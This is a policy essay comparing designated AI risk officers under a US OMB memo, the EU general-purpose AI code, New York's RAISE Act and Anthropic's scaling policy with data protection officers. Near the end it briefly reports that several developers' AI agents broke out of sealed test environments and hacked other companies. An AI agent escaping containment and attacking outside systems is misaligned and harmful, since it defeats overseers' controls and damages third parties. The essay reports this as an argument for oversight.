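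Suppose an agency wants software that recommends which disability claims to reject. Under the memo, it would be "high-impact" because its output would be a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights. The agency would first have to test it, write an impact assessment and arrange an independent review. An official would then accept the remaining risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose the official who answers for the programme's results, who is usually not the chief AI officer.

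Only the chief AI officer can let a programme skip a safeguard. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary with the reasons.

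A DPO has no such power, and the GDPR would probably bar anyone with a duty to promote AI from serving as one. The American rule is more transparent, because the public can read why an agency waived a test, whereas managers who reject a DPO's advice need not tell anyone outside the organisation.

Both the tests and the waivers depend on how the agency classifies a system. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). EU law lists hiring as high-risk. An agency's chief AI officer can overrule a classification at any time, but an officer with a mission to spread AI has little reason to.

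An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements. This sanction is stronger than those in most rules for DPOs or security chiefs. But the memo gives the public no right to enforce it, so the main outside check is OMB, which also wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU has a separate code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. One chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic risk", the large-scale harm that only the most advanced models might cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Under Commitment 8, signatories divide the work of managing these risks into four responsibilities, and the code describes one way to allocate them that regulators will presume to be adequate.

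Suppose a developer is preparing a model that is much better at biology than its last one. The executives who run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of research, own that risk and have to manage it and put safeguards in place. Another executive, perhaps a vice president for safety, is responsible for support and monitoring. This person carries out risk assessments and is not allowed to run research or products as well. The head of internal audit might provide assurance by telling the board whether the process works. A board committee oversees all of this.

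The rule that keeps the vice president out of research and products resembles the GDPR's rule on conflicts of interest. The post is also more senior than most DPO posts because its holder must belong to top management. But the vice president does not necessarily decide whether to release the model. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and each developer chooses who gives final approval.

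The code gives a chief risk officer as an example of who might do the monitoring. Banks that appointed one went on to hold more risky derivatives, and Pernell and colleagues traced this partly to the risk officers' own professional aims. Barring the officer from running products would not prevent that, because a monitor who thinks the job is to get as much capability as possible past the safety thresholds would still satisfy the rule.

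Commitment 8 is more specific than the GDPR about resources. It requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with a responsibility. A DPO can still read a contract without a budget, but a safety team needs computing power to do any testing, because testing an advanced model means running it thousands of times.

The code offers weaker protection. It lists several signs of a healthy risk culture, including that the company does not retaliate against people who give regulators information about systemic risks. That would not help a vice president who lost influence for giving unwelcome advice inside the company. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter said that current EU protection for whistleblowers has gaps, and asked the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, to open a dedicated channel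 for them.

The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the code does not give a developer the full legal presumption of compliance that official European standards would. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that lawmakers have since removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU. The binding duty is therefore to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer that has not signed the code may organise this work differently.

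Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. Two days earlier, in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported on OpenAI's account of how its practices fit the code.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the division into four responsibilities because that part most needs clarifying. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the text, compares the text with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist.

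A checklist could make enforcement easier, because the AI Office can ask a developer which executive does the monitoring and what else that executive runs. It could also encourage the formal compliance that Waldman found in privacy offices. A developer can quickly fill four roles on an organisation chart, but the chart won't show whether the vice president attended the meeting that set the release date.

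### New York dropped its named official

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act no longer requires developers to designate senior staff. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 required large developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Hochul had already negotiated changes with lawmakers by then, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

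The amendment replaced the original article with a text much closer to SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Under the new wording, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must publish a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risks, including their "internal governance practices", but they can choose those practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows a similar duty in California to publish a framework and comply with it.

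The amendment also changed the test for a large developer from spending on computing to annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Developers must still give the state the names of a main contact and two substitutes. These people only have to receive the state's inquiries. They need no expertise or authority, so a developer could choose three junior lawyers.

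The regulator is the Department of Financial Services, which also enforces the state's security rule for financial firms. It will require a small New York mortgage lender to name a senior person responsible for security, but not require a company building some of the world's most powerful AI models to name one for safety. The department can write rules to implement the Act, but it is uncertain whether it could use them to restore a duty that lawmakers removed.

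A named post can still become binding indirectly, through a developer's own framework. From 1 January 2027, a large developer that violates its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. If the framework requires a safety officer to approve each release, a release without that approval breaks the law. The developer can remove the officer from the framework, but it must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days. A cautious company may therefore prefer not to mention an officer.

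### Posts that companies create themselves

Outside government, a "chief AI officer" usually has a different job. Many companies hire one to spread the use of AI and judge that person by how many departments adopt it. That incentive may make the officer a poor choice to check the company's AI, even if no one else there knows more about it.

Some developers have instead named a person to run their safety policy. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more capable, included a responsible scaling officer, a post no law required. The officer oversaw the policy, received staff reports of violations and told the board about serious ones. The officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model was safe enough to release.

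Anthropic gave the job that month to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who understood the models and was hard for colleagues to ignore. But under the EU code, published the following year, a developer is presumed to comply only if the executive who monitors risk does not also run research. A chief science officer better fits the code's description of a risk owner, so a company with this arrangement would need someone else to monitor risk.

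Researchers now grade developers' published safety policies on whether they include such roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes criteria for an executive risk officer with enough resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. This grading encourages developers to create the roles, but it measures only what their policies say.

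There is much less evidence about how such posts work in practice. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that outsiders see little of how developers pass worrying findings about biological risk up the company and respond to them.

### How the AI posts compare

The table matches each AI role to the closest of the three earlier types of named person, which were the independent adviser, the operational owner and the executive who signs. "Not stated" means the rule has no express requirement.

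| Role | Design | Expertise | Resources | Access to the top | Protection | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer of a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 26) | Owner, for one system | Competence and training | "Necessary support" | Not stated | Not stated | National regulators |
| Signer of the declaration for a high-risk system (AI Act) | Signatory | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | National regulators, and an independent assessor for some systems |
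| Chief AI officer in a US agency (M-25-21) | Adviser, with an owner's power to waive safeguards | Significant expertise in AI | "Appropriate resources" | Advises the agency head | Not stated | OMB; published waivers |
| Risk owner (EU code) | Owner | "Suitable" executives | Staff, money, information and computing power | Member of top management | No retaliation for informing regulators, as an example of good practice | AI Office |
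| Risk monitor (EU code) | Adviser | Not stated | The same as the risk owner | Member of top management | The same, plus "sufficient independence" as an example | AI Office; auditors where appropriate |
| Contacts for the regulator (RAISE Act, from 2027) | None of the three | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Department of Financial Services |
| Responsible scaling officer (Anthropic, 2024 policy) | Owner, with a share in release decisions | The company decides | The officer oversees them | Reports serious violations to the board | The company decides | None when Anthropic created the post |

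None of these posts comes with a DPO's legal protection against dismissal, and none of the rules requires an executive to certify each year that the organisation managed its AI risks properly. The EU code's monitor has the strongest position on paper, but the code is voluntary.

Whether lawmakers should strengthen these posts depends partly on how closely AI risks resemble those that DPOs and security chiefs handle. Four differences affect the case for requiring such a post.

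### Few developers, but many users

European regulators oversee more than 700,000 organisations that have registered a DPO. The experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the number could grow, because the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a fixed amount of computing, and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass that level within a few years.

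Germany originally relied on an officer inside each firm because the state could not inspect them all, but a regulator can inspect ten firms. The same experts recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, which would be 7 to 20 per developer. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the developers.

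The small number of AI developers weakens the case for a named post as a substitute for inspection. Inspectors still need someone to question, though, and checking ten officers properly is far easier than checking 700,000. The small number is also a practical reason to give AI safety executives stronger protection than DPOs. A dismissed DPO can apply to thousands of employers, while an AI safety executive who falls out with one developer has perhaps a dozen others to try, all of which may have heard about the dispute.

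Few inspection staff are in place so far. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's RAISE Act office, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, less than four months before enforcement begins (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Large developers will pay for the office through a yearly charge, so it may grow. But the federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

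The old German reasoning applies in full to organisations that only use AI, because thousands of employers will use hiring software and no regulator can watch them all. Responsibility is also spread along a chain of companies. One company may build a model, another adapt it and a third put it into a product that the employer buys. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sets out which of the Act's duties fall on each group. The person an employer appoints to oversee the software will often be unable to find out why it ranks people as it does, so the post is useful only if the supplier has to answer questions.

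### Harms that are harder to count than breaches

A database theft has a date, a number of stolen records and a list of victims. AI harms can be harder to use as a measure of an officer's work. New York's definition of a catastrophic risk concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In most years no developer will have such an incident, however well or badly its safety officer does the job. An applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may never learn that a machine was involved.

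Even the tests that officers rely on are hard to compare. GovAI found that developers assess biological risk with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so two officers at different companies could test equally dangerous models and honestly report different risks. Martino Lena argues that developers also have to decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to record their key decisions and give the records to the AI Office on request, but the public would not see them.

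This difference weakens the case for a named post, because a regulator that cannot count harms will judge the officer by documents. Such documents protected the employers Edelman studied. Rules can reduce the problem by funding independent tests. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on who is qualified to carry out these tests and how to keep them independent.

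Hiring is an exception because an employer can count how many women and men its software recommends, much as American employers already report the race and sex of their staff. If the law required employers to publish these counts, an overseer of hiring software could have a measurable result.

### Young incident reporting

Breach notification laws are more than 20 years old, but duties to report AI incidents are only now starting. Signatories of the EU code have 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. From January 2027, developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

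The definitions leave large gaps. In New York, the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while under the EU code the theft alone must be reported within five days. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was reportable under the AI Act but that later incidents may not be.

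Someone has to decide within days whether an event meets a definition that no court has interpreted. According to the EU code, the relevant information is often spread across a company and can be lost or overwritten before anyone realises it matters. Both are reasons to name a person who must collect the facts and has the authority to file the report. At Uber, the person who knew about the breach had strong reasons to hide it, so a second executive should also receive the information.

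New York's three contacts do not fill this gap, because they answer questions from the state and have no duty to look for incidents. Technology workers can report dangerous AI development through the state attorney general's portal, even if an officer stays silent.

The shortage of incident reports also makes the job harder for AI safety officers, who have few cases to learn from. A new security chief, by contrast, can study two decades of breaches to learn how attackers usually get in. New York will publish its first summary of AI incidents in January 2028 at the earliest, without naming companies.

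### One large decision

Security chiefs make many small decisions and can reverse most of them. If a patch breaks a bank's payment server, the bank can remove the patch. An AI developer makes a few very large decisions, above all whether to release a model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot get back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

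Competition across the industry puts pressure on a safety officer who delays a release, because even a month's delay has to be defended to colleagues who can see a competitor's announcement. In September 2026, according to Spangler, executives of several major AI companies called for everyone to slow down together, which suggests they did not think one company could easily do so alone.

This strengthens the case for a named post, but mainly for one with a share in the decision. If managers overrule an adviser about a marketing email, the adviser can raise the matter again the next week, but after a model is released there may be nothing left to advise on. The regulator may not have seen the full evidence by then either, because the AI Office can let a signatory deliver its complete safety report up to 15 business days late if the signatory sends an interim version first.

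Giving the risk monitor a veto would have the same drawbacks as giving one to a DPO, but requiring a signature would avoid some of them. Because a release happens on a particular day, a law could require the chief executive and the risk monitor each to sign, before that day, a statement of what the tests found. The monitor could refuse to sign without blocking the release, and the chief executive would then have to choose between releasing without that signature and waiting.

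AI models can also be dangerous before release. Spangler describes how, in the months before Gilman's appointment, several developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. An officer who first sees a model when the company is ready to release it would have missed those incidents. New York therefore requires large developers to send regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models.
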